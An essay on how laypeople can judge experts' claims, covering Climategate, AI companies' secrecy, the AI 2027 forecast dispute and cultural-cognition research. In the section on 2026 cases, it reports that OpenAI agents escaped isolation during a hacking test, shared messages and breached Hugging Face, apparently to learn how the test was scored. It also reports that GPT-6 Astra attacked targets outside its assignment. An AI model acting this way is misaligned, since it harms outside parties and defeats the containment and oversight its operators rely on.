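A refusal to share data or methods should worry a layperson less in fields where sound researchers often refuse too. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a researcher's work is sound. If sound researchers in the field refuse 5% of requests for data and unsound ones refuse 30%, a refusal should reduce that confidence to 40%. If the figures are 40% and 60%, confidence should fall only to 73%.

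Some reasons for refusing to share are good, such as protecting patients' privacy or obeying a contract that forbids passing data on. A layperson can ask whether the stated reason covers everything the source is withholding, and whether the source applies it to friends as well as critics.

### The Climatic Research Unit

The Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia compiles one of the main records of land temperatures. In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit, someone put about 1,000 of its emails online without permission, and several looked very bad. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010) quotes a reply from CRU's director, Phil Jones, to an Australian earth scientist who had asked for the raw data. Jones said that CRU could not pass some of it on. He added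 that he would refuse even if the World Meteorological Organization agreed, because "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it".

In 2005 Jones wrote to Michael Mann about Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, who had criticized Mann's hockey stick graph and had wanted CRU's station data for years. If they ever heard about Britain's new Freedom of Information Act, he wrote, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone". The email appears in the report of the Independent Climate Change E-mails Review, which the university commissioned from a team led by Sir Muir Russell, a former civil servant.

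CRU had withheld less than many people assumed. Anyone could download most of the raw temperatures from American archives. When CRU first published its record in 1986, it listed all 3,276 weather stations. The 2006 version used 4,138 stations, and CRU did not list about 1,000 newer ones. Critics had been asking for the station list since 2002. In 2007 the university refused a formal request on the grounds that the raw data were public, but those data didn't show which stations CRU had used. It released the list that October, after an appeal.

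CRU did have a good reason to withhold some of the temperatures, because national weather services had supplied them on condition that it not share them. The university's vice-chancellor told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that he was longing to publish everything, but seven countries had refused permission and half had not yet answered. These agreements cannot explain why CRU withheld a list of stations, and Jones's email suggests that they were not his only reason for withholding the temperatures.

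CRU also shared data selectively, sending station data to Georgia Tech but refusing to give the same data to Jonathan Jones, a physicist at Oxford. According to the *Decision Notice* (2011) from the ICO, which enforces Britain's information laws, CRU's university argued that the data were already easily accessible and that releasing them would harm international relations. Both could be true if they applied to different stations, but the ICO ordered the university to release the data (The Register, *ICO orders release of (mostly useless) weather station data*, 2011).

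Russell's team found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" at both CRU and the university. It also found evidence that someone might have deleted emails to prevent later requests for them. The MPs were more sympathetic, saying that climate scientists did not normally publish all their raw data and code, though they thought Jones should have handled the requests better. Refusing was therefore a fairly weak sign of bad work in that field. But NASA already published the data and programs behind its own temperature record, so openness was possible.

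The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review checked whether CRU's secrecy had hidden a fault in its temperature record by trying to build a record without CRU's help. The team downloaded temperatures from two public archives and wrote the necessary code in less than two days. Its curves agreed very well with CRU's, whether or not the data included adjustments for changes such as a station moving. The team concluded that the CRU scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt.

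The test showed that CRU had not doctored the trend, but it could not have revealed a fault in the archives everyone was using. Russell's team expressly gave no opinion on whether the record was correct. The MPs cited better evidence on that question: two satellite records built from entirely different data also confirmed CRU's findings.

A separate panel led by Lord Oxburgh, a geologist, examined CRU's research. *Panel rules out malpractice by climate scientists* (Johnston, 2010) quotes its conclusion that there was no evidence of deliberate scientific malpractice. But the panel criticised the scientists for not always using the best statistical techniques, according to *Climate Scientists Cleared of Malpractice Accusations in Hacked Email Case* (Inside Climate News).

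One of the complaints about honesty was justified. Jones had prepared a graph of past temperatures for a 1999 World Meteorological Organization report. One set of tree rings implied that temperatures had fallen since about 1960, although thermometers showed that they had risen. Jones replaced the later part of that curve with thermometer readings, in his words "to hide the decline". Russell's team thought the graph misleading because neither the caption nor the text explained the replacement. But the team also found that scientists, including those at CRU, openly discussed the tree-ring problem in their papers. A layperson using Anderson's tests would have been right to object to the graph and the secrecy, but wrong to conclude that the temperature record was false.

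Some critics did not trust the inquiries either. Montford, in *Climategate Inquiries*, complained that they were hurried and not independent enough. One of his examples was that the Royal Society had let CRU suggest papers for Oxburgh's panel to read. These are fair reasons for caution. The university had commissioned two of the three inquiries, and the MPs, short of time before an election, held only one session of oral evidence. Their independence matters less for the temperature test, because the Independent Climate Change Email Review (2010) put its code online that October, so anyone who suspects Russell of a whitewash can run it.

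Anderson's marker also covers evading peer review. A layperson can easily look up whether a journal has published something, but CRU's papers passed review at reputable journals without all the data and code, and the Independent Climate Change E-mails Review warned against treating peer review as a guarantee that research is valid. It is also easy to accuse someone of subverting peer review. In one email a scientist promised to keep two papers out of a UN climate report "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is", but Russell's team examined three alleged cases of subversion and found no evidence of it. The marker is even less useful for AI, where companies announce many important results in their own reports and academics post papers online before any journal accepts them. A researcher who avoids journals but publishes enough for critics to repeat the work is more accountable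 than one who publishes in a journal but withholds the data.

### Can openness mislead the public?

*Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore 2018) attributes most of the controversy over the emails to laypeople misreading scientists' private conversations. The philosopher Stephen John goes further in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, using climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be open, transparent, sincere or even honest with the public.

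Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, describes John's model of how laypeople come to accept a scientific institution's claims. They assume that the institution works well enough for its claims to meet scientific standards, and that claims which meet those standards deserve belief. Climate sceptics usually accept the standards but suspect the institution of ignoring them for political or financial reasons.

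John argues that many people judge scientific institutions by a false picture of science. They may think, for example, that good scientists are never dogmatic. In practice, a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until someone can gather enough evidence for it. If people with the false picture see how scientists really work, they may reject well-supported claims. John accepts that openness might eventually teach them a better picture. But if it delays action on climate change in the meantime, it could do more harm than good.

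John makes a similar argument about uncertainty. Suppose one wolf is attacking the sheep, and the shepherd knows the villagers will come only if he shouts that there is a pack. His exaggeration gives them the true and useful belief that the sheep are in danger. John calls this "well-leading", as opposed to misleading. But he forbids "wishful speaking", asserting poorly established claims for some purpose other than giving people true beliefs.

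John's argument is about what scientists should show the public, so it doesn't justify CRU's clearest failure, which was withholding a list of weather stations from a critic who knew how to use it.

Figdor thinks John takes the public's deference to science for granted. People now choose between scientific institutions, television channels, companies and social media, so scientists have to earn their trust, and openness is one way to do it. She compares scientists with the New York Times, which now explains how it verifies reports from the war in Ukraine and why it leaves some sources unnamed. She also thinks John's ban on wishful speaking should cover his shepherd, who manipulates the villagers' beliefs in the same way. Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, argues that experts such as scientists have strong duties to be open and honest because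 they hold positions of public trust.

Moore adds the practical objection that scientists cannot admit to well-leading people without ruining the effect. Well-leading works only on an audience that already trusts the scientists and does not find out. He compares it to the paternalism of doctors in a 1961 survey, about 90% of whom preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Hiding the untidy parts of science also leaves the public with a false picture of it, which could do the same damage after the next leak.

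John's policy would also make second-order assessment harder. If scientists sounded equally certain whether their evidence was strong or weak, laypeople couldn't use that certainty to judge the strength of the evidence. The policy might lead people to trust scientists more while giving them less reason to do so.

Moore takes John's worry seriously. He cites research finding that fund managers perform worse when clients ask them to explain their strategy than when clients look only at the yearly returns. Managers who have to explain themselves do what looks sensible to the client instead of what they think will work. But Moore points out that nobody can wait a century to check a sea-level forecast before acting on it. The same applies to forecasts of an AI catastrophe, so people have to examine how the forecasts are made, even though they may misunderstand the process.

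Most laypeople do not do this themselves but rely on what Moore calls trust proxies, such as MPs, newspapers or campaign groups with the time to look closely. Many people got the wrong idea about CRU from reading a few leaked emails, but the MPs and Russell's team could ask the scientists what they had meant. Moore also thinks distrust can improve science. AIDS activists challenged how doctors ran clinical trials without rejecting medicine, and their criticism may have led to better research.

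*Lying increases trust in science* (2025) concludes that openness about good news increases trust while openness about bad news reduces it, and that lying is therefore currently the best way to gain the public's trust. It proposes teaching people that science is fallible. Laypeople can start by not punishing candour, since a laboratory that reports its failures isn't necessarily worse than one that reports none and may only be more honest.

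### Good reasons for secrecy about AI

Companies that sell access to AI models usually withhold much more than CRU did, including their training data, methods and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores AI developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 that year, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The organisers had changed some of the questions and added companies, so the fall may overstate how much disclosure declined.

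Companies have three main reasons for secrecy. The first is security, because anyone who had a model's weights could run it without the company's safeguards. The second is misuse. For example, a full account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help a real attacker. The third is trade secrets, because a rival could copy a training method that cost a lot to develop. Testers also have a reason to hide exam questions, because a model trained on them will get a misleadingly high score.

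A good reason for withholding data or methods makes the refusal less suspicious. For example, if a company has to keep its results secret whether they are reassuring or alarming, outsiders should not hold the secrecy against it. But they still have only the company's word for what the results are.

Most of these reasons justify less secrecy than companies may claim. The danger of misuse is a reason to hide a recipe for a weapon, but not the number of trials, the failure rate or who marked the answers. A company can still show the recipe to a vetted expert. It can also let experts review trade secrets under a confidentiality agreement.

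The test applies equally to warnings and reassurances. An employee who hints at frightening unpublished results is asking for trust, and so is a colleague who says that unpublished tests prove the safeguards work. The employee may have signed a confidentiality agreement, which would be a good reason to say no more. Withholding matters most for claims about what the newest systems can do, and less for the broader arguments about catastrophe, because most of those are public and open to criticism.

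### Three cases from 2026

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI says results without such a proof could contain errors.

Mathematicians can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it, so keeping the model secret barely affects whether readers can trust the theorems. Even with Lean, someone has to confirm that the statement the computer checked means what the manuscript claims. But OpenAI's honesty hardly matters, so its theorems deserve the highest grade of the three cases. The manuscripts are weaker evidence of the model's ability, because they don't show how often it failed and only OpenAI can say how many attempts there were. A model that succeeded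 722 times in a thousand attempts would be far more impressive than one that needed a million.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

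METR saw records that OpenAI could have kept private, so the public can rely on more than the word of the company that made the mistake, though it still has to trust METR's judgment and trust that OpenAI provided everything relevant. The break-in is the most certain part, because Hugging Face had disclosed it before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. The counts are fairly trustworthy. METR's explanation of the agents' aims is less certain, because it depends on interpreting what they wrote and did.

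Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the hardest of the three to check. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude "leads", and it rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Outsiders cannot see the work, and Anthropic says it used its own models to rate who led it.

A constant bias in Claude's favour can't explain the rise from February to August. If the rating models had wrongly credited Claude with a fifth of the work that people led, the true August figure would be only 7.5%. But the same mistake would have produced a figure of at least 20% in February, and the reported figure was lower. A change in the rating models, or in the kind of work they rated, could still explain the rise.

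Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing how it made the ratings, and it has good reason not to publish its research records. But it could let independent engineers rate a random sample of the tasks under a confidentiality agreement. Without such a check, the 26% deserves the lowest grade of the three and is best treated as a company's estimate of itself, whether people cite it to warn about runaway progress or to advertise Claude.

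### Who gets to look inside?

Outsiders with special access can find things that ordinary users can't. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested it with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, although nobody had asked it to. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, so someone with an ordinary account would probably not have discovered this.

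Companies have promised more access of this kind. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that includes an external auditor. The Associated Press describes it as an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it.

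The value of this access will depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, what they may see, and whether they can publish bad news without the company's permission, all of which a layperson can look up. Montford's complaint about Oxburgh's panel would apply equally to an AI company that chose which records its auditor could read.

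## When does repeating a refuted claim discredit a speaker?

Critics who can see a speaker's data and methods may find a mistake, and laypeople can then watch how the speaker responds. Some speakers keep repeating the claim as if nobody had refuted it, which Anderson calls dialogic irrationality.

Speakers can gain a lot by repeating a refuted claim. Anderson cites research in which repetition made a claim easier to recall, and so easier to believe, while people forgot that they had heard it debunked. A listener who judges claims by how familiar they sound will tend to side with whoever repeats themselves most.

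### The missing fossils

In Anderson's invented exchange, an opponent of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist answers by citing the fossils that run from Sinonyx, a four-legged hoofed animal, through Pakicetus, Ambulocetus, Rodhocetus and others to modern toothed whales. Over this sequence, the hind limbs disappear and the nostrils move from the front of the head to the top, where they form a blowhole. The opponent then repeats that there are no transitional fossils.

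A layperson who has never heard of Pakicetus can see that this is not an answer. But suppose the opponent had said that Ambulocetus and Rodhocetus cannot be transitional because they are reptiles. Both were mammals, yet Anderson says nobody could then accuse the opponent of dialogic irrationality. He would have addressed the palaeontologist's examples and given a reason for rejecting them, so his reply would have the form of a rational response. A listener would have to know something about the fossils to see that the reason is false, and the test is meant for people without that knowledge.

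This loophole is smaller than it looks, because a false answer gives critics something new to check. The palaeontologist can reply that both animals were mammals, which a listener can look up in a minute. If the opponent keeps calling them reptiles without responding, he is again repeating a refuted claim, and this one is easier to check than the first. The test therefore works better over several rounds than over one.

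Scientists may never have heard of a rival theory, and in that case their silence about it proves little. Anderson therefore requires proof that the two sides engaged with each other. The hockey-stick dispute met this requirement because the congressman who misstated the official committee's conclusions plainly knew about its report.

### Why losing a debate is different

Goldman's test compares how well two experts answer each other. The expert who does this better has what Goldman calls "dialectical superiority", in a passage that Avitabile and Demichelis (2024) quote in *Expanding epistemic public trust*. He considers it an inconclusive sign that the expert has more information or a better method for using it.

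Goldman's test assesses competence, while Anderson's assesses responsibility. A scientist who is lost for words on stage does badly on Goldman's test, but Anderson would object only if the scientist kept making the claim as if nobody had challenged it.

The better debater may even be the less reliable source. Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, imagines a scientist debating someone who believes the Earth is flat. Scientists usually cite a limited number of reasons that the Earth is round, so the opponent can prepare a plausible answer to each. But there are virtually unlimited bad arguments for a flat Earth, so the scientist can't prepare for them all. Written exchanges give the scientist more time, but laypeople have to work hard to follow them, and a fake expert can use a language model to write impressive rebuttals.

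Many scientists refuse such debates. Harris points out that refusing makes them look closed-minded and their challengers open-minded, even when the scientists are right that a debate would waste their time.

Anderson's test avoids some of these problems, because nobody fails it by being slow or by declining an invitation. But people who can always think of an answer also seldom fail it, so a layperson learns much more from a failure than from a pass. Suppose 4% of careful speakers and 40% of careless ones would repeat a claim without answering a refutation. A layperson who starts out 50% confident that a speaker is careful should drop to 9% after a failure but rise only to 62% after a pass.

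### Applying the test

Before accusing a speaker of dialogic irrationality, a layperson needs to establish four things:

- Someone has publicly refuted the claim.
- The speaker knows about the refutation, for example because they have replied to other parts of it.
- The speaker has since made the same claim again, and not a weaker version of it.
- The speaker has not answered the refutation, either on that occasion or anywhere a reader could reasonably be expected to look.

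Readers can settle most of this with dates, links and quotations. It is harder to decide whether a criticism is a refutation. In the fossil exchange this is easy, because the claim is that no examples exist, so one good example would refute it. Most scientific criticism is less decisive. A critic may say that a sample is too small or that a model leaves something out, but the claim may still be true.

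A layperson who can't tell whether a claim has been refuted should say only that an objection to it has gone unanswered. This is a milder charge, but it still matters if the objection is specific and the critic has relevant expertise. A speaker who keeps repeating the claim without answering such an objection is dogmatic in Anderson's sense, even if the objection turns out to be wrong.

Critics can also raise objections faster than anyone can answer them. If each objection takes a minute to make and an hour to answer, an hour of objections creates sixty hours of work. No speaker should have to answer all of them, and one written answer should count whenever the same objection is repeated. A layperson can ask the critic which objection matters most and check whether the speaker has answered it. This is easier if the speaker has already said what would change their mind.

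### Do experts help the discussion along?

Avitabile and Demichelis think Anderson's idea should also cover how experts talk to laypeople. They add a seventh criterion to the six that Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmuş proposed in 2019 for public trust in science: when public interests are at stake, an expert's moves in an argument should not hamper public discussion.

Their example is a simplified version of an exchange on an Italian talk show in April 2021. The scientist Andrea Crisanti said lockdowns work and save lives. Claudio Borghi, a politician, objected that the epidemiologist John Ioannidis had found little or no benefit from them. Crisanti replied that the nullity of what Borghi had said spoke for itself. This reply gave viewers no reason to prefer Crisanti's view to the one Borghi had attributed to Ioannidis, though Crisanti had not repeated a refuted claim.

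Borghi also objected that Crisanti was an expert on mosquitoes, not on human viruses. This time Crisanti gave a reason, saying that he knew what makes diseases spread and that the ecology of an epidemic does not depend on the organism causing it. Avitabile and Demichelis think only this second reply gave viewers grounds for trusting him.

They propose that experts should say "p, because q" instead of just "p". If another expert says "not p, because r", laypeople can ask the first about r and the second about q, even if the two experts never meet. Laypeople can do this without understanding q. Crisanti's dismissal closed off a question that turned out to be worth asking. A week later, Ioannidis appeared on the same programme and corrected what Borghi had attributed to him.

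Crisanti gave a reason, but it was at best overstated, because malaria needs mosquitoes to spread and influenza does not. Avitabile and Demichelis's criterion has the same loophole as Anderson's test, since a bad reason satisfies it too. But another expert can challenge a bad reason more easily than a bare assertion.

The criterion also shouldn't require scientists to debate everyone who challenges them. A scientist who declines to debate the shape of the Earth but links to a clear explanation of the evidence has done more for public discussion than one who debates and loses.

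### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, came out in April 2025, backed by a computer model that forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. The model built on METR's measurements of time horizons, meaning how long the tasks an AI system can complete would take a person. The forecasters published the code and offered to pay people who found mistakes.

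In June 2025, titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which is almost as long as the forecasters' own write-up. This critic also caught the Forecasting Research Institute's misreported 23%. They trained as a computational physicist and say they are not an AI expert, so they belong on about the fourth step of Anderson's scale. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the draft for factual errors and replied in a comment soon after publication. The forecasters published a much longer *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* around the end of the year.

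The easiest criticism for an outsider to check concerned a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed time horizons rising along a steep curve. When new AI models came out, Scott Alexander, who wrote the scenario's text, said that they had landed on "the faster curve we predicted". Kokotajlo said more cautiously that the data seemed consistent with the prediction. titotal objected that the curve did not come from the forecasting model. The graph's caption described each doubling of the time horizon as 15% easier than the last, while the model's write-up used 10%.

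The forecasters admitted this, apologised and added curves from the real model to the graph. They also reported another bug that they had themselves found in the original curve. But they argued that the mistake had understated their case, because the published curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's central forecast. This looks like an answer, and it makes some sense. If AI systems were keeping up with the steeper curve, they were ahead of the model, which is evidence for an earlier date. It also means that the new data had not confirmed the model's forecast, although some readers would have understood Alexander to say that they had.

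Another criticism was about how much AI tools speed up AI research. titotal ran the model backwards and got a research speed for 2022 of about 0.6 times what it would have been without AI tools. Yet one of the forecasters had estimated that the tools had made progress 3–30% faster.

The *Response* traces this to a bug. The model started with research going 1.1 times as fast as without AI and ended, on Lifland's estimate, at 8.5 times. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of the two speeds, about 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains alone, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives about 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast back by nine months. A layperson can check this arithmetic with a calculator, but would need a programmer to confirm that the code did what the forecasters describe. The better evidence for most people is that both sides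 agree the model was wrong.

Publishing the code did not guarantee that anyone would spot such problems. titotal's critique appeared more than two months after *AI 2027* came out. *The practical value of flawed models* describes someone who had explored the code earlier, distrusted the growth curve and switched it off, but missed many of the problems titotal found.

That growth curve was the subject of the most important disagreement. In a little under half of its simulations, the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

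4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The starting time horizon does not appear in this sum. As titotal pointed out, a system that can do only a nanosecond's work would therefore reach an infinite time horizon on the same date as one that can do 15 minutes' work.

The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In their view, doublings get easier because the systems become more capable, not because time passes, so a much weaker system would begin with slower doublings. This answers the objection directly, so they can keep using the curve without being dialogically irrational, though it doesn't settle whether they should. They think long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so a system that improves at some long tasks will improve at the rest. titotal doubts this, partly because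 AI systems have fewer examples of long tasks to learn from.

A layperson can't settle that by watching the exchange, and the data couldn't settle it either. titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's measurements. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders would arrive within a year, in about ten years, or never. The forecasters said they agreed with this part of the critique, but that they should have given the accelerating curve more weight.

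Two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, found problems in the model, and the forecasters found a few more themselves. Correcting these problems moved the median in one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500. Lifland first commented that the criticism would not significantly change the forecasters' overall median, and later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would. titotal also made corrections, and apologised for calling one omission from the write-up a falsehood when the missing item was in another section.

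Both sides pass Anderson's test easily and did a lot to help public discussion. The blogger thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised titotal for sharing code and giving the forecasters a chance to respond, but thought the critique too strict in places and objected to the word "bad" in its title. This conduct gives a layperson reason to believe both sides when they report what the model did, though it doesn't show when superhuman coders will arrive.

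People who cite the forecast may do worse. A campaigner who has read the correction but still presents the original graph as the model's prediction is repeating a refuted claim. So is a sceptic who keeps saying the forecasters expected superhuman AI by 2027 after learning their medians were later. When they published, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. In November 2025 they added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, not their median.

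### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Also in June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models designed to reason through a problem before answering. They gave the models puzzles of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. Many people took this as proof that the models do not really reason.

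A rebuttal soon appeared under the names of Alex Lawsen and Claude Opus, an AI model. It argued that the models had run out of space to write their answers, since a tower of 15 disks takes at least 32,767 (2¹⁵ − 1) moves, and that some of the puzzles about ferrying pairs of people across a river were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people without breaking the rules, but the models had scored zero for not solving these puzzles.

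The river-crossing objection refutes part of the paper, and anyone who can program can confirm this by having a computer try every possible crossing. But it does not explain all the failures, because Apple's researchers also reported that one model failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

The objection about space is also only partly right. Lack of space can explain the models' failures on the largest towers, but probably not their failures at around ten disks. A ten-disk tower takes 1,023 moves. At about ten tokens (the word fragments in which models write) per move, the solution takes roughly 10,000 tokens, far below the researchers' limit of 64,000. A layperson who knows the formula can do this calculation.

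Lawsen later said that he had written the rebuttal as a joke and that it contained mistakes. Someone fails Anderson's test if they know this and still cite it as a decisive refutation of Apple's paper, or if they know about the impossible crossings and still count them as failures of reasoning. Before accusing Apple's researchers of the same thing, a reader should compare the first version of their paper with later ones to see how they treat those puzzles.

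Most people who cite the paper have probably never seen the rebuttal, so they are not being dialogically irrational, though they may still be wrong. The paper tested models from early 2025 on a few puzzles. Anyone who uses it now to show that AI can't reason, and therefore can't be dangerous, needs evidence about current systems and a reason to think that a system must be good at such puzzles to do serious harm.

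## Do ordinary people reach sound verdicts with these tests?

People may need only a few dates and links to find out whether a speaker has answered a refutation, but they have to want to look and then judge what they find fairly. Anderson thinks many citizens who could do this are not inclined to. A Gallup poll she cites found that the share of Americans who thought claims about the seriousness of global warming were exaggerated rose from 30% in 2006 to 48% in 2010, while climate scientists became more confident.

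### One expert, two opinions

Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested for cultural cognition, the tendency to judge experts by one's own values, in an experiment with about 1,500 American adults. They classified participants by whether they favoured hierarchy or equality, and by whether they put the individual or the community first. Participants saw a photograph of a fictional author, his impressive academic record and a passage from his book on the climate. Some read that global warming was a serious risk, and others read that the risk was low. The table shows how many agreed that he was a "trustworthy and knowledgeable" expert.

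| | Author says the risk is high | Author says the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian communitarians | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchical individualists | 23% | 86% |

The author's record was the same in both versions, so anyone who went by Anderson's scale of expertise would have given the same answer to both. Instead, approval fell by 38 points among egalitarian communitarians and by 63 among hierarchical individualists when he said something they disliked.

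Hierarchical individualists were 59% less likely than egalitarian communitarians to perceive a scientific consensus that people are causing global warming, so both groups probably thought they were siding with the scientists. If people discount each expert who disagrees with them, they will also miscount the experts on each side, and may reject a consensus while believing they accept it.

The swing can occur without bias, because what people say is evidence of whether they know what they are talking about. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the risk is high and, after seeing an author's record, 80% sure that the author is a real expert. If real experts get such questions right 90% of the time and impostors 50% of the time, the reader should become 87% sure of the author's expertise when the author says the risk is high, but only 59% sure when the author says it is low. For a reader who is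 90% sure that the risk is low, the two figures are reversed. Both readers are reasoning correctly from what they already believe, so good credentials do little to correct the one who is wrong.

Some people who denied that the author was an expert may not have meant it. Levy notes in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* (2025) that people often report beliefs they don't hold, to support their political side, to annoy others or for fun. Someone might tick "disagree" to express their dislike of climate policy.

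Values alone also can't explain why Americans came to disagree about the climate. In 1998, slightly under half of both Republicans and Democrats thought global warming was happening. By 2008, 41% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought so. Anderson thinks that industries threatened by climate policy, partisan broadcasters and misleading news reports made the question political. One study found that nearly 60% of climate articles in the New York Times and the Washington Post suggested uncertainty about whether warming was happening or what caused it, while the figure for newspapers from New Zealand and Finland was 9%.

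Anderson's worry that correcting a false claim could make people believe it more now looks exaggerated. Some experiments had found this effect by 2010, but Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired.

### People who start out wrong

The philosopher Johnny Brennan (2020) argues that novices will find Anderson's tests much harder to use than she expects. He thinks people with mistaken opinions need the tests most but will be the worst at using them, because they usually lack the background knowledge to apply them accurately and are motivated to resist the answer. One of his examples is William Happer, a physicist who denies that people are causing climate change. Brennan regards Happer as an epistemic trespasser, someone who makes judgments outside his field, but asks how a novice could know that.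 Levy thinks the case is even harder because climate science draws heavily on physics, so being a physicist doesn't show that someone is outside the field.

A person who applies every test correctly can still reach a biased verdict by testing more speakers on one side than on the other. Suppose one in ten speakers on each side of a dispute misquotes opponents. A reader who checks twenty speakers from the other side and two from their own has an 88% chance of catching at least one opponent but only a 19% chance of catching an ally. The reader will probably conclude that the other side is dishonest and will have evidence to cite.

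Brennan proposes that novices assess themselves as well as the experts. In the climate experiment, they could ask whether they would have trusted the same author if he had said the opposite. This takes little effort, and people can do it on any subject. But people tend to notice bias more readily in others than in themselves, so those who would benefit most from the question may sincerely report that they found no bias. A rule that does not depend on self-knowledge, such as checking the same number of speakers on each side, is probably safer.

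Jamie Carlin Watson and Martin Hinton both replied to Brennan in the online journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective. Watson compares the novice to the crew in Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, who look for a creature that may not exist using a map that shows only ocean. The comparison fits novices who don't know what expertise in a field looks like, and so can't tell when they have found it. Hinton asks whether novices can be taught to choose well and is more hopeful about teaching them to reason. Brennan agreed that they were right to temper his optimism, which he had already called "reserved".

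Watson also suggested that people work in "epistemic teams", rather than alone, to identify experts. A team might catch mistakes that its members would miss individually, provided they don't all start with the same opinion. But in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (2025), he rejects the view that someone has expert authority only if the public regards them as an expert, and argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

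### Levy's case against the tests

Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further than Brennan. He accepts that credentials, consensus, interests and records are the right things to look at, and that people do look at them. He denies that doing so can rescue someone who is at a loss or trusts the wrong people. His argument has five steps:

1. A novice cannot judge the scientific question directly, so philosophers offer tests of the experts instead.
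2. In a dispute that persists, applying any of these tests raises a further question that only experts can answer.
3. Experts who pass judgment outside their own field are unreliable, and knowing that a judgment was made in this way is a reason not to rely on it.
4. Novices who use the tests to settle such a dispute are also passing judgment outside their competence, and have even less training, so their verdicts are at least as unreliable.
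5. The tests therefore only extend trust that people already have. They pass it from a university to its graduates, for example, or from a journal to its authors.

The second step needs the most argument, and Levy defends it test by test. Agreement among experts counts for more if they reached it independently, but scientists have to rely on one another, and how much they should do so differs between fields. Only someone who knows glaciology can say whether glaciologists defer to each other too much. Climate sceptics can therefore dismiss the consensus as groupthink, and a novice can't show that they are wrong. Nor can a novice refute sceptics who dismiss citation counts by saying that mainstream scientists refuse to cite their critics. Checking for conflicts of interest raises a similar problem when both sides have them.

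A good track record may be for the wrong skill, so track records can be harder to judge than they look. If a mechanic's new brake pads work, the driver learns that the mechanic can replace brake pads but still doesn't know whether the old ones needed replacing. In harder cases, experts can't agree about what happened even afterwards. During the Covid pandemic, some economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect harm that lockdowns did to health. To judge that accusation, people would need to estimate how many deaths a recession causes. One study linked the recession of 2008 to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, but other research finds that total mortality tends to fall when the economy shrinks.

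If Levy is right, people on both sides of a dispute already use the tests. Those who reject climate science also check credentials, but they rely on institutions that vouch for the wrong people. The average Fox News viewer and the average New York Times reader both trust the expert whose title appears in the caption or the article because they trust the outlet that chose the expert, so asking either of them to check more carefully would not help.

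Levy would therefore improve the information people receive rather than their judgment. When trade spread beyond people who knew each other, buyers could no longer rely on a seller's reputation, so governments, trade associations and stock exchanges developed ways to vouch for goods and credit. He wants something similar for claims, with reliable sources reaching more people and widely trusted institutions endorsing well-tested findings. He admits that this could give governments and companies a dangerous amount of power.

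Levy's argument is strongest when a novice tries to settle an evenly matched dispute. It is less convincing as a general case against the tests, because novices can be less reliable than experts and still find the tests useful. Someone whose checks pick the better of two sources 60% of the time is a poor judge but still does better than chance. Levy himself says that the tests filter out some unreliable testimony.

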